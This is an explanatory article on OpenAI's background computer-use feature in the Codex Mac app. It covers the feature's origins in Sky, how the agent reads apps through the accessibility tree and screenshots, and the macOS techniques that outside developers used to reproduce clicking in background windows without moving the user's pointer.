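# Background computer use in OpenAI's Codex app for macOS

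## What OpenAI released in April 2026

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out software tasks. On 16 April 2026, OpenAI added background computer use to the Codex desktop app for macOS. This lets Codex view the windows of other Mac apps, click in them and type into them while the user works in a different app. Much of the technology came from Sky, a Mac assistant that OpenAI had bought six months earlier, while Sky was still in beta.

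### Codex before the update

An agent is a model that works towards a goal by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) describes how Codex runs this cycle. Codex sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a command that prints the contents of a file. Codex runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. One user request can set off hundreds of these rounds, which end when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool.

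An agent can therefore do only what its tools allow, and for its first year Codex worked mainly by running commands and editing files. OpenAI released a command-line version in April 2025 and a web version in May. *Introducing Codex* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the web version as a cloud-based agent that could work on many tasks in parallel. Each agent had its own container, an isolated computing environment with the user's code and no internet connection. OpenAI said the agent could read and edit files there and run commands such as tests.

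The Mac app followed on 2 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had designed it to be more intuitive than earlier versions, which might attract people who were not software engineers. OpenAI presented the app as a place to supervise several agents at once. Each agent had its own thread and could work on a separate copy of the same code so that the agents' changes did not conflict. By default, an agent could edit files only in the folder or branch where it was working and had to ask before running a command that needed broader permissions, such as network access. A Windows version came out on 4 March.

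On 8 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Codex had passed 3 million weekly users, according to Business Today's *OpenAI Codex celebrates 3 million weekly users* (2026). In June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put the figure at more than 5 million, over six times the number at the Mac app's launch. That implies Codex had roughly 800,000 weekly users in early February, and that the number nearly quadrupled in the two months before the April update.

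### APIs, plugins and the screen

Most Mac apps have a graphical interface of windows, menus, buttons and text fields that people use with a mouse and keyboard. Some also have an API (application programming interface), a defined way for other programs to send the app requests without using its graphical interface. Whether an app has an API matters a great deal to anyone who wants to automate a task in it.

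Suppose a shop keeps its accounts in an old invoicing program, and the owner wants every unpaid invoice from March in a spreadsheet. If the program has an API, a short script can fetch those invoices. If it has neither an API nor an export command, somebody has to open the window, pick March from a menu, scroll through the rows and copy them out. A script could imitate those clicks, but its author would have to work out in advance where every button is, and a moved window or an unexpected warning box could send the next click to the wrong place.

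Computer use means operating software through its graphical interface by reading the screen, clicking and typing. An agent doing this checks the result of each action before choosing the next, so it may be able to handle a warning box.

OpenAI still treats computer use as a second choice where a more direct route exists. *Computer Use*, its documentation for the feature, recommends a dedicated plugin or MCP server for fetching data and for repeated operations. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to offer tools and data to a model. In Bolin's example, adding a weather server to Codex's configuration gives the model a forecast tool, which it can call with a latitude and longitude without opening a window or clicking anything.

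A plugin is a package that adds tools, app connections or instructions to Codex. It can contain MCP servers and what OpenAI calls skills, which are bundles of instructions, scripts and other material for a particular kind of task. Computer use is itself a plugin, which the user installs from the Codex settings. It lets Codex operate software that nobody has written a connection for, such as the shop's invoicing program.

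### The announcement of 16 April

OpenAI released the update for the more than 3 million developers who, by its count, used Codex every week. In *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026), OpenAI announced that Codex could now use all of the apps on the computer by "seeing, clicking, and typing with its own cursor". It also said that several agents could work on one Mac in parallel, "without interfering with your own work in other apps".

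The words "in other apps" limit OpenAI's promise not to disturb the user to apps that the agents are not using. The promise does not cover an app that a person and an agent want to use at the same time, so OpenAI's documentation advises people who want to keep browsing during a task to have Codex use a different browser. "All of the apps" was also slightly overstated, since the same documentation rules out terminal apps and Codex itself.

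OpenAI staff had shown the feature to journalists the day before. According to VentureBeat, Andrew Ambrosino, who led development of the Codex app, told them that Codex could launch, click on and type into any app on the machine. Caffrey Lynch, from OpenAI's communications staff, stressed that Codex did so in the background, "as opposed to taking over your entire computer". This background operation was arguably new. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival in coding agents, already offered computer use, but VentureBeat judged that its Claude desktop app did not let an agent use a cursor in the background across all of a user's apps.

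Engadget's *OpenAI's latest Codex update builds the groundwork for its upcoming super app*, which covers the same briefing, attributes OpenAI's advantage to a "secret sauce" that lets the user and the agent work in tandem. The phrase does not explain the mechanism, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who inspected the installed software or rebuilt the behaviour themselves.

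The update also included image generation, more than 90 plugins, an in-app browser for commenting on web pages under development, and a preview of memory, which lets Codex carry preferences and corrections from one task to the next. Computer use was available only on macOS at first and was due to reach users in the EU and the UK later.

### From Sky to Codex

Sky came from Software Applications Incorporated, a start-up that former Apple employees Ari Weinstein, Conrad Kramer and Kim Beverett founded in 2023. Weinstein and Kramer had earlier created Workflow, an automation app that Apple bought in 2017 and turned into Shortcuts, according to Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Acquires Sky, a Still-in-Beta System-Wide AI Automation Tool for the Mac* (2025).

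Federico Viticci, who writes about Apple software, used an early build of Sky for two weeks before previewing it in MacStories' *From the Creators of Shortcuts, Sky Extends AI Integration and Automation* in May 2025. A keyboard shortcut opened a small floating text field, where the user typed a request in ordinary language. While reading an article in his browser, Viticci asked Sky to send a link and a summary to a contact. Sky found the page's address, had a language model summarise the article and prepared a text message for him to approve. Another time, he selected a table of flights in his email app and asked for calendar events. Sky took the flight details directly from the email window and drew up the events.

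Viticci was impressed that this worked with any app, whether or not the app's developers had planned for it. Sky could read the contents of a window even when the window was not at the front. Pressing both Command keys captured what Sky's developers called a Skyshot, a picture of the front window with a text version of its contents. To take actions, the build he described used ready-made tools for Calendar, Messages, the Finder and a few other parts of the system, along with scripts and shortcuts that users could add. He did not describe Sky clicking through other apps. But when he wrote about Codex in April 2026, he compared it with the computer use he had tried in Sky the year before, and said he had withheld some details in 2025. Clicking may have arrived in a later build, or he may have left it out of his earlier description.

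OpenAI announced the purchase on 23 October 2025. The whole team was to join, about a dozen people according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Acquires AI Startup Founded by Former Apple Employees* (2025). Neither side disclosed the price. OpenAI (2025) said that an investment fund with ties to Altman had held a passive stake in the start-up, and that two independent committees of its board had approved the deal. OpenAI then planned to bring Sky's Mac integration into ChatGPT, and the announcement did not mention Codex.

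There is good evidence that the Codex feature descends from Sky. Viticci reported in MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* that after he installed the computer-use plugin, Codex's configuration file listed the location of a program named SkyComputerUseClient. The name alone doesn't show how much of Sky survives, but Cassinelli also wrote in *Shortcuts Lead Ari Weinstein, Now at OpenAI, Talking Computer Use for Codex* that Weinstein and his team had turned what they built for Sky into the Codex feature. Cassinelli was introducing a video in which Weinstein explains the feature.

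Viticci had used both Sky and Codex, so he could compare them. Like Sky, Codex reads an app mainly through the accessibility tree, the structured list of windows, buttons and text that macOS provides to screen readers. The steps for granting permissions also came from Sky. The visible difference is that the agent has its own cursor, which Sky lacked. The cursor wiggles to show that the model is thinking, follows playful paths across the screen and takes its colour from the desktop wallpaper.

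The other change was speed. Sky's computer use had run on Anthropic's Claude models, and Viticci found it considerably slower than Codex running GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that he did not consider fast. The difference was larger with Codex's fast mode or with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a quicker model that he recommended for simpler tasks. He published no timings, and he was comparing a day with Codex against his memory of test builds from the previous year. This is an experienced user's impression, but it is plausible because an agent has to wait for the model at every step, and those waits add up over a long series of clicks.

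### Why Codex and not ChatGPT

By April, OpenAI had put the technology in Codex rather than where it had said it would. A journalist at the briefing asked why the company had chosen Codex over the better-known ChatGPT. Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, told VentureBeat that OpenAI had no stronger agent, and that extending what Codex could do on people's own machines had felt natural because it already ran there. He added, "We will make it make sense at some point."

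The practical half of that answer is fairly convincing. The Codex app could already run commands and edit files on the user's machine, ask for permission, and run several agents in separate threads, and computer use needs much the same capabilities. ChatGPT's Mac app still relied on an older feature that worked with only some apps, and Viticci wanted OpenAI to bring the Codex plugin there too.

OpenAI told reporters that half of Codex's users were already giving it tasks other than coding, according to MacStories' *OpenAI Unveils Codex “Superapp” Update with Computer Use, Automations, Built-In Browser*. But Sottiaux also said, "This release is about developers," Engadget reported. Both statements can be true if many of the people asking Codex to sort through messages or write up documents were programmers, which seems likely given the product's history.

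Sottiaux also said that a wider audience would come later, and that OpenAI was building its "super app" in the open. The company planned for this single desktop program to combine ChatGPT, Codex and its Atlas web browser. Two weeks before the release, Heath (2026) had reported in *Inside OpenAI's super app plan* that Codex was to be the program's foundation. Alexander Embiricos, the product lead for Codex, told him that the company eventually wanted to bring the Codex agent to ChatGPT's 900 million users without making them learn anything new. Under that plan, putting computer use into Codex first postponed the promise OpenAI had made when it bought Sky. The delay was short, as the Codex app became part of a new ChatGPT desktop app on 9 July.

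## How Codex reads a Mac app

Codex appears to read an app's window by using a screenshot and the accessibility tree together. The tree describes the window's controls as text. OpenAI mentions the screenshots but not the tree in its guide to the feature, so the details of the tree come from outsiders who inspected the plugin or built similar tools.

### One cycle, from request to check

A user can start a task by naming an app. One of OpenAI's sample requests is to open @Chrome and verify that a checkout page still works after the latest changes. The best public record of what happens next is *Codex App の Computer Use は何をしているのか* (2026), an article on the Japanese developer site Qiita that documents calls to the plugin's tools and what they returned.

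In testing, the tool `list_apps` returned a list of apps on the Mac and marked the ones that were running. Another tool, `get_app_state`, reads a single app. When Apple's Stocks app was showing its first-launch welcome screen, `get_app_state` returned the welcome text and a Continue button. After a click on Continue, a second reading returned a watchlist and news headlines, with the Nikkei 225 index at 62,713.65.

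The log of one click in Stocks contains the app's identifier and the number 12, which referred to one element in the window. The reply contained an updated text description of the window and a new screenshot, so Codex can check the result of a click without making a separate request.

If Codex handles Chrome in the same way, one cycle of the checkout test would go like this:

1. Codex calls `get_app_state` for Chrome and receives the accessibility tree and a screenshot.
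2. The model finds the postcode field in the tree and asks for a tool that fills it in.
3. The plugin carries out the request in Chrome's window.
4. Codex receives the new state of the window, and the model checks whether the field now holds the postcode.
5. If it does, the model moves on to the next control. If not, it tries something else.

A whole test of the page would take many such cycles.

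### What the tree contains

*TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) describes an open-source tool that gives agents access to the accessibility tree. Each element in the tree can have a role, such as button or text field, a name, a value, a position and size, a state, such as enabled or selected, and a list of actions that the app will perform on request.

Here is an invented and much simplified tree for a checkout form:

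```
window "Checkout"   position 200,100   size 800 x 600
  group "Delivery"
    [11] text field "Email"      value "ana@example.com"
         position 240,180        available: set value
    [12] text field "Postcode"   value ""
         position 240,240        available: set value
    [13] checkbox "Gift wrap"    value off
         position 240,300        available: press
  [14] button "Pay now"          disabled
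       position 240,620          available: press
```

The model can infer from this that the postcode is missing and that the payment button is disabled, probably for that reason. It can send a command to fill in element 12 and, once the button is enabled, another to press element 14. Tools built by outside developers usually pass such a press to the app as a request to perform the button's own action, so the model doesn't need to locate the button.

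A model that has only a screenshot must find the words "Pay now" in the picture and estimate a point inside the button, say 300,640. If an error message then appears above the form, the button moves down and a click at 300,640 lands on whatever has taken its place. The model can also mix up coordinate systems, which Liu and colleagues describe as a common failure. On a high-resolution Mac display, for example, the point 300,640 may correspond to pixel 600,1280 in the screenshot.

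A screenshot also leaves out some of what the tree contains. For example, Liu and colleagues note that it can show the word "Send" without revealing whether the word belongs to an enabled button or what should change after a press. The Qiita article suggests that named elements may help explain why Codex felt faster than expected, since the model doesn't have to search the picture for every target. That is a reasonable guess, but the article doesn't compare Codex's speed with and without the tree.

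Element numbers can also fail, because a window can change between the reading and the click. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that controls can share a name, move, disappear or be replaced. If the checkout page redraws itself, number 14 might no longer refer to the payment button. The paper's tool, developed mainly at Microsoft Research, looks up the live element just before each action and does not act if the original element has gone, even when another control has a similar name. The inspections of Codex's plugin do not establish whether it makes a similar check.

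### What the plugin installs

Viticci found version 1.0.750 of the plugin on his Mac in April 2026, and the Qiita article examined version 1.0.780 in May. The later version consisted of a few small text files and a Mac app called Codex Computer Use, which contained a second app.

One of the text files is a configuration file with the command that starts the inner app's program, SkyComputerUseClient, as an MCP server on the user's own machine. Codex sends its requests to this server, which offered nine tools:

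| Purpose | Tools |
|---|---|
| Finding and reading apps | `list_apps`, `get_app_state` |
| Using a control | `click`, `perform_secondary_action`, `set_value` |
| Moving things | `scroll`, `drag` |
| Using the keyboard | `press_key`, `type_text` |

Most of the names are self-explanatory. `perform_secondary_action` is presumably for actions other than an ordinary press, such as opening a shortcut menu. `set_value` and `type_text` look like two ways to fill in a field, the first by replacing its contents in one step and the second by typing the text.

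Another text file, SKILL.md, contains the plugin's skill, which is its written instructions for the model. The first instruction is to prefer more specific plugins, as OpenAI's documentation also recommends. Most of the rest specify which actions require the user's confirmation. The skill governs how Codex uses the nine tools, which the compiled programs provide.

The outer app runs a program named SkyComputerUseService, which seems to capture the screen, read the accessibility tree and operate the controls. The Qiita author inferred each program's role from the file names and the tools' behaviour. Both programs are compiled, so the inspection could not show how they communicate or how the plugin turns an app's raw tree into the text the model receives.

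The same basic arrangement seems to have remained after the Codex app was merged into the ChatGPT desktop app. Desktop Insights' *Codex Computer Use* (2026), a catalogue entry based on an analysis of the program, lists version 26.708.1000366 on 12 July, three days after the merger, and describes a 59 MB program written in Apple's Swift language and signed by OpenAI. A user of a later version of the merged app complained in *Codex desktop app on macOS continuously creates zombie SkyComputerUseService processes* that the app launched a new copy of the service about every 1.6 seconds, even when Codex had no computer-use task. OpenAI still tells users of the ChatGPT desktop app to install Computer Use as a plugin. The list of nine tools comes from the May version, and OpenAI may have changed it since.

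### Where the tree falls short

The tree contains only what an app's developers, or the software they built the app with, put into it, so some controls have a role but no name. For example, a row of three icons at the top of the checkout page might all appear as "button". The screenshot shows that the second icon is a shopping basket, so the model can match the picture to the element by its position and still press the button by number.

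*Inside macOS window internals* (Bonacci, 2026) describes Cua Driver, an open-source program that Bonacci and his colleagues at the company Cua built in the days after the Codex release to reproduce its background computer use. Cua Driver can return the accessibility tree, a screenshot or both. It returns both by default because the screenshot helps when labels are empty or several controls share a label. Using the tree alone works best in apps such as Calculator and Notes, where it closely matches what a person would see.

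Missing names also cause problems for people who use screen readers, who hear "button" three times and can't use the icons to tell the buttons apart. Liu and colleagues argue that developers who label their controls properly help both these people and AI agents.

Content that an app draws for itself, such as a game, a map or a drawing canvas, is harder to read. The tree may contain no entries for the individual objects in it. In the video editor CapCut, Liu and colleagues found useful entries for menus, dialogs and some buttons, but an agent had to work visually with the timeline, the previews and the handles for trimming clips. In these cases, the model has to estimate the target's coordinates from the screenshot alone.

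Some apps also create the rows of a long list only when they are about to appear, so an order history with 500 entries might have only 20 in the tree. A screenshot won't show the missing rows either, so the agent has to scroll and read the app again.

Other trees contain too much. Viticci, who had used older Mac tools based on the same technology, wrote in MacStories that finding an element often meant going 20 levels deep. Liu and colleagues recorded an agent scheduling a meeting in Zoom. The first reading had 52 elements after filtering, but later readings had 412 after the scheduling window opened and 468 with the date picker open. Each reading took between 0.24 and 0.85 seconds, which is quick enough, but the model then has to process all the text.

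Developers deal with this by trimming the tree or searching it. Tessl's *cua-driver*, a set of instructions for Cua Driver, gives a length of about 42,000 characters for a full reading and about 2,000 for a search for one control. Wang and colleagues compared two descriptions of the same window in Obsidian, a note-taking app. The standard version from a widely used benchmark took 30,526 tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, and theirs took 1,237. Trimming can remove an element that the agent needs later, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. A screenshot can expose the omission by showing a control that the text lacks. The model can then request a fuller reading, if the tool allows one, or click the control's position in the screenshot.

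Web browsers cause the most trouble for an agent that works in the background. The Cua Driver developer f-trycua explained in a proposed code change that Chrome and other browsers built on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, don't build an accessibility tree for their web content until assistive software asks for one. The first reading can therefore come back empty or contain only the title bar. Electron apps such as Slack, Notion and Discord have the same problem, because Electron uses Chromium to run web pages as desktop apps.

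Even a complete tree may become outdated. Bonacci found that these apps stop updating it when other windows cover theirs. If the agent presses "Pay now" in a covered Chrome window and the page changes to an order confirmation, the tree might still contain the payment form. An agent relying on the tree could conclude that the press had failed and pay twice. A current screenshot would show the confirmation. Bonacci's own remedy was an undocumented macOS function that keeps the tree updating while the window is hidden.

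*macOS can support two cursors at the same time*, from the developers of the Bridge agent, reports the same weakness: Chrome and Electron apps in the background often supply only part of the tree, and requests to press a control are unreliable there. Bridge's developers got the full tree by making the app treat its window as active without bringing it to the front. Their solution differs from the one in the other account, and neither account establishes which one OpenAI uses, if it uses either.

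According to an older set of Cua Driver instructions on SkillsMP, a site that collects agent skills, a web page's contents appear in the tree only when its browser tab is selected. A hidden tab isn't visible in a screenshot either, so the instructions recommend opening each page in its own window.

Finally, the tree can be wrong about the result of an action. In a test by Wang and colleagues in the image editor GIMP, an agent typed the word "Square" into a field, but the updated tree left out the new value. The agent took a screenshot, which showed the word, and then pressed OK through the tree. Without the screenshot, it might have typed the word again. An app can also accept a request to press a button without doing anything useful, so an agent should check the state of the window as well as whether the request went through.

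### Structure first or pixels first

The designer of a computer-use tool must choose which source the agent tries first. Starting with pixels lets the agent work with anything a person can see, regardless of how well the app supports accessibility. OpenAI offers developers a computer-use tool that works this way. In the loop OpenAI describes, the developer's program carries out the model's clicks and keystrokes, captures the updated screen and sends it back, repeating until the model returns no more actions. The Codex plugin follows much the same loop but adds the text of the accessibility tree.

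Liu and colleagues argue for starting with structure because a click on a screenshot combines several decisions: which control to target, how to operate it, and what would count as success. When the click fails, it is hard to tell which decision was wrong. To separate these decisions, their tool, Tactile, observes the app, chooses a target, acts, and then observes again to verify the result.

Tactile also tries methods in a fixed order. It uses the accessibility tree wherever that offers a suitable target. If not, it looks for visible text with optical character recognition (OCR), which finds words in an image and gives their position. For things like icons and canvases, it falls back on the model's own reading of the screenshot. This last resort is also needed because OCR can miss text that is low-contrast or in an unusual font. Tactile doesn't present the tree as a replacement for vision,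 and it lists many of the tree's faults.

Wang and colleagues let the model choose the order. Their tool, Hybrid Computer Use, offers both the tree and screenshots alongside the agent's usual commands and code, and a written skill explains what each is good for. In their tests, GPT-5.4, the OpenAI model that Viticci used with Codex in April, made 80% of its desktop calls through the tree. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 made 94% of its calls through screenshots and simulated mouse and keyboard input. A tool that always required the tree might therefore suit one model better than another.

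Many agents in these tests also used one source for looking and the other for acting. GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.7 each did this on roughly 30% of the tasks where they used the screenshot tool, using it only to look and performing their desktop actions through the tree, as in the GIMP case. Designers may therefore not have to choose between screenshots and the tree, since a picture can be better evidence of what happened even when a named control is the better way to act.

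When the researchers took the tree away from GPT-5.4, its success rate fell. When they took away the screenshot tool, its success rate did not clearly change, but it needed more steps. This suggests that the tree is more useful than screenshots, though the agents could also run commands and edit files, which gave them other ways to do some tasks that would otherwise have needed a screenshot.

Codex seems to combine the two approaches. Viticci described screenshots, clicks at coordinates and AppleScript (Apple's language for controlling apps) as fallbacks to the tree. The Qiita author found a screenshot in the result of an ordinary click, so Codex probably receives screenshots even when it doesn't need them to choose a target. Nobody outside OpenAI has measured how much the model relies on each approach.

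Neither paper tests OpenAI's plugin. Liu and colleagues compared Codex with and without Tactile, and Wang and colleagues compared their tool with Cua Driver, mostly on Linux. Their results suggest that combining text and pictures, as the plugin does, is sensible, but they can't show how well OpenAI has implemented it.

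## How Codex clicks and types without taking the user's cursor

Codex probably operates many controls by sending the app a request, which doesn't involve the pointer. Where an app doesn't support that, Codex probably sends clicks and keystrokes to that app alone. OpenAI has not published how Codex's clicks reach an app, so these explanations come mainly from developers who built tools that behave similarly.

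### One pointer, one focused window

Suppose a user is writing an email in Mail while Codex tests a checkout page in a Chrome window behind it. The Mac has one pointer, which the user is moving. It also has one front app, Mail, and one window with focus, which developers call the key window and which receives everything the user types. An inactive app may have no key window, according to Apple's *keyWindow* documentation.

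Keystrokes go to the key window, but a mouse click goes to whatever window lies under the pointer, according to Apple's *Handling Events in Windows* (2009).

Both rules cause problems for an agent working in the background. If Codex simulated ordinary typing, the postcode for the checkout form would go into the email. If it simulated an ordinary click on "Pay now", the click would land on whatever covered that button, perhaps the Send button in Mail.

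The rules exist to protect the user. The Eclectic Light Company's *Events, handlers, and focus* (2016) gives the example of a dialog in a window further back. Someone who clicks that window to bring it forward might accidentally hit the Dismiss button, and would be annoyed if the dialog vanished.

An ordinary simulated click also moves the pointer, as Bonacci found when he first tried to reproduce what Codex does. The click enters the same input stream as a physical mouse click, so macOS moves the pointer to match. To click a covered window this way, a tool must first bring the window forward. If the window is on another Space (one of the Mac's virtual desktops), the whole screen can switch to that Space while the user is typing.

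Developers of computer-use tools had generally accepted this. In an OpenAI video transcribed in FindTube's *Computer use in Codex*, Ari Weinstein said that every other implementation he had seen "takes over your entire computer". Bonacci, posting as frabonacci (2026) in *Drive any macOS app in the background without stealing the cursor*, blamed macOS, which has no official function for operating an app without touching the cursor.

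In some native Mac apps, people can also operate a window without bringing it forward by holding Command while clicking. In April, a Hacker News commenter named krackers wondered whether Codex was imitating those clicks, but added that fewer and fewer apps support them.

### Three ways to press a button

A program can operate another app's button in three main ways. This comparison draws on the accounts by Bonacci and Bridge:

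| Method | What the user would notice | Which apps respond |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the control to perform its accessibility action | Only the change in the app's window | Most native Mac apps; Chrome and Electron apps less reliably |
| Send a click or keystroke to one app | Usually only the change in the app's window | Many apps, though some ignore clicks while in the background |
| Send a click or keystroke through the system-wide input stream | The pointer moves, and the app usually has to come to the front | Nearly all apps, including games |

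An accessibility action is a request, such as "press this button" or "set this field to SW1A 1AA", that macOS provides for assistive software. The target app carries out the request itself, so its window needs neither focus nor the pointer. Bridge reports that these requests alone are often enough to complete a whole task in TextEdit, Finder or System Settings. According to Bonacci, they also work on windows hidden behind other windows.

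After other commenters pointed to accessibility actions, krackers looked at how Apple's code handles them and found that they bypass the queue of mouse and keyboard events that an app normally reads. An app that ignores background clicks therefore doesn't block these actions by doing so.

Codex seems to prefer this method. The Qiita article *Codex App の Computer Use は何をしているのか* recorded a click in Stocks that identified its target by element number, and Viticci described clicks at coordinates as a fallback. Weinstein said in the video that Codex can use GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a model that can't process images, because the accessibility framework supplies a text description of the app. These accounts are better evidence of how Codex chooses a target than of how it presses it, because a tool could find a button in the accessibility tree, look up its position and send an ordinary click there.

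The second method uses a public macOS function that delivers an event to one running program. The event bypasses the shared input stream, so the pointer does not move. This works well for typing. Bonacci found that keystrokes sent this way reached only the chosen app, and Bridge uses the same function to type text one character at a time.

Clicks are harder. In the discussion with krackers, the developer of BetterTouchTool, an app for customising how a Mac responds to input, called the function "mostly broken when used on its own". Another commenter had tried to build something similar about six years earlier. They remembered clicks working in native apps but not in apps built on Chromium, which got the real pointer's position from macOS and ignored the position in the event. In the checkout example, Chrome would then place the click at the user's pointer, which is over the email.

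The system-wide stream avoids most of these problems because the click arrives by the same path as a person's. A tool can limit the disturbance by bringing the app forward for a single action and then restoring the previous app. Cua Driver does this as a last resort. The user would still see the windows jump and might type a few letters into the wrong one.

### Why a background window may ignore a click

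A click that reaches the right app may still not operate the control under it, because the first click on an inactive Mac window often only activates the window. When a control does respond to that first click, developers call it click-through. According to Apple documentation quoted in a post on an Apple developers' mailing list, *Turn off background click behavior on a window?*, most parts of a window don't support click-through, but many controls do, including standard buttons and sliders.

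Users can't always tell by looking which controls support click-through. A button made with SwiftUI, one of Apple's toolkits for building interfaces, loses click-through if its developer gives it a custom style, according to *Enable SwiftUI Button Click-Through for Inactive Windows on macOS* (2024). Developers who know about the problem can restore click-through with extra code. An agent could therefore see two ordinary-looking buttons in a screenshot and find that only one responds to clicks in the background.

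Some apps make further checks before processing a click. Bridge found that many of these apps test whether the window is the key window, is the main window and has focus. The main window is the one where the user is chiefly working, and it can differ from the key window. When someone types into a small search panel, for example, the panel can be the key window while the document behind it remains the main window. A background window normally fails these tests, and the app may then discard the click.

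Typing can run into a similar problem, because keystrokes may reach the app without going to the right field. For Chrome and Electron apps, Cua recommends clicking the field in the background before typing.

### Making an app active without raising its window

The usual remedy is to make the app behave as though its window were active while leaving the window where it is. Bonacci describes activation as two separate operations. The first tells the app that it has focus, and the second tells WindowServer, the part of macOS that manages the windows on screen, to bring the window forward. A tool can perform only the first.

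This technique is older than Codex. Bonacci copied it from yabai, which arranges Mac windows in tiles and has for years been able to focus a window without raising it. AutoRaise, which brings forward the window under the pointer, has an experimental option that does something similar. According to its documentation, the option relies on undocumented functions and might not work in future versions of macOS.

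The technique also fails if an app raises its own window. Firefox used to do this whenever yabai gave it focus, as a user reported in Mozilla's *Firefox raises window when it gains focus when using yabai*. Firefox's developers fixed the problem in version 97.

To make a background app active, Bridge instead sends it a message that it has become active, followed by a click in the middle of its window. The app treats this as the user's first click on an inactive window and starts accepting input. Normally, the user's app would then receive a message that it had lost focus, and the background app would come to the front. Bridge intercepts that message, so the user's app stays in front. It keeps intercepting until the agent has finished, so that later clicks don't take focus.

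The software also detects when the front app changes. If the user switches to the app the agent is operating, the software doesn't need to activate it secretly.

A picture of the result in Bridge's article shows Apple Music and Chrome both with coloured close, minimise and zoom buttons. macOS normally dims these buttons in inactive windows, so both apps appear to be in an active state.

According to Bridge, the click in the middle of the window only activates the window. That seems too strong, because standard buttons often accept click-through. The click might press an OK button in the exact centre of a small dialog, for example. Bridge does warn developers to avoid the top-left corner, where a click could close or minimise the window.

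Activation may also explain why OpenAI's promise not to disturb the user covers only "other apps". An app has at most one key window at a time. If the user and Codex type in different Chrome windows at the same time, each needs their own window to be the key one. Giving Codex a different browser, as OpenAI advises, avoids this conflict.

### The second cursor is for the user to watch

macOS has only one pointer, and none of these methods needs a second. The cursor that appears to make Codex's clicks is almost certainly a picture. The developer of BetterTouchTool explained that a program can display such a picture by moving a small transparent window around the screen. Bridge calls the second cursor "visual theater" and points out that the clicks would work without it.

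OpenAI says that Codex clicks and types "with its own cursor", which fairly describes what the user sees but would be misleading as an explanation of the mechanism.

Weinstein said his team put some effort into the movements of Codex's cursor because people watching Codex want to understand what it is doing. The arrow turns to point in the direction it is moving. OpenCodexLabs' *Open Codex Computer Use* (2026), a note on another open-source imitation of the feature, argues that people can't trust an agent's work in the background without a visible cursor or some other trace of its actions.

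A drawn cursor has uses beyond supervision. Bonacci has agents record product demonstrations, and the drawn cursor is the only one in the finished video because his real pointer never enters the window.

### Two reconstructions that disagree

Bonacci published Cua's reconstruction on 23 April 2026, a week after the Codex release, and Bridge followed about a month later. Both use accessibility actions where possible and otherwise send events to a single app. They differ on whether a tool also needs private macOS functions, which Apple does not document for outside developers and may change without notice.

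Bonacci concluded that it does. When he sent clicks with the public function, they worked everywhere except in Chrome, which appeared to reject them because they didn't look enough like clicks from a real mouse. Chrome accepted clicks sent through SkyLight, a private part of macOS that controls windows, though he doesn't fully understand why.

Bridge says the public function is "completely sufficient" and that SkyLight is not the important part. In its developer's tests, Bonacci's method of activating an app was unstable, while combining an activation message with a click was very reliable.

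If Bridge's method works in Chrome, private functions aren't strictly necessary. The method has some independent support. Before Bridge published its account, the developer of BetterTouchTool had described essentially the same approach, which combines the public function Bridge uses with another that intercepts an app's events.

However, the methods differ less than they seem to. Bridge calls public functions, but it also fills in undocumented parts of the events and has to recognise focus messages for which Apple provides no stable public names. According to the article, the approach depends on low-level macOS behaviour and perhaps even on bugs. An update from Apple could break either tool.

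The developers may also have been testing different things. Bonacci wanted to operate the play and full-screen controls of a YouTube video in a background window. Browsers restrict these controls more than ordinary links, to stop web pages from starting videos or filling the screen by themselves. Bridge reports success in every app its developer tested, but it doesn't list the apps or say how many attempts were made. The same article says some techniques fail entirely in certain apps. Cua's documentation for a later version of Cua Driver, which also runs on Windows and Linux, still lists SkyLight among its Mac methods.

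Both developers have software to promote, so each has a reason to present its method as the better one. Cua gives Cua Driver away but has customers for its agent software, and Bridge invites readers of its article to join the waiting list for its agent. But both have published their code, so other developers can check how it works.

The code is good evidence that an outside developer can make a Mac behave this way, but weaker evidence of how OpenAI does it. Cua Driver needs the same two macOS permissions as Codex, Accessibility and Screen Recording, but so would many other designs. Bonacci suggested that the former Apple employees on the Sky team might have had a head start with the undocumented parts of macOS, which is plausible, but he offers no evidence that they used those parts in Codex.

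### Where background control fails

The limits these developers found are probably more useful to someone trying Codex than the dispute about private functions. The limits apply to the developers' reconstructions, so Codex may handle some cases better or worse. But an app that rejects a certain kind of event will reject it from any tool that sends it the same way.

Bonacci could not get right-clicks to work on ordinary web content in the background because Chrome and other Chromium browsers turned them into left-clicks. An agent trying to open the shortcut menu for a product photo might open the photo instead. Links and buttons in the accessibility tree were less of a problem because the tool could request their menus through an accessibility action. For the rest of the page, he saw no solution except a browser extension.

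Games and 3D tools were harder to control. Blender, a 3D modelling program, and apps made with the Unity game engine ignored events sent directly to them and accepted clicks only from the system-wide stream, after a pointer movement. Cua Driver has to bring these apps to the front briefly, and the user's pointer jumps. According to Cua's later documentation, the same applies to apps that keep checking whether they have focus.

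Cua reports that a window built with SwiftUI can lose its accessibility tree while it is on a Space the user isn't viewing. The agent may still be able to capture an image of the window, but it can't find controls by name.

As in the GIMP test, the tree can be wrong about whether an action worked. Electron apps, web pages and apps made with Catalyst, Apple's system for bringing iPad apps to the Mac, can report a new value for a field without applying it. Cua Driver therefore marks such a result as unverifiable and recommends another method. For web pages, Cua suggests tools that work directly on the page's structure and don't need focus.

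Cua also tests its background actions. An action passes only if something in the app changed while the focus, window order, real pointer and front app stayed the same. A click that works but briefly raises the window would fail.

### The Windows version takes over the desktop

When OpenAI brought computer use to Windows on 29 May 2026, it told users to expect Codex to move the pointer, type and take over the foreground, according to The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex’s Computer Use* (2026). Codex could not work in the background while someone used the same Windows session. The target app also had to stay on the visible desktop, according to KOCPC's summary of the documentation.

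On a PC, the user in the checkout example would have to stop writing the email until Codex had finished, because both would be using the same pointer and keyboard.

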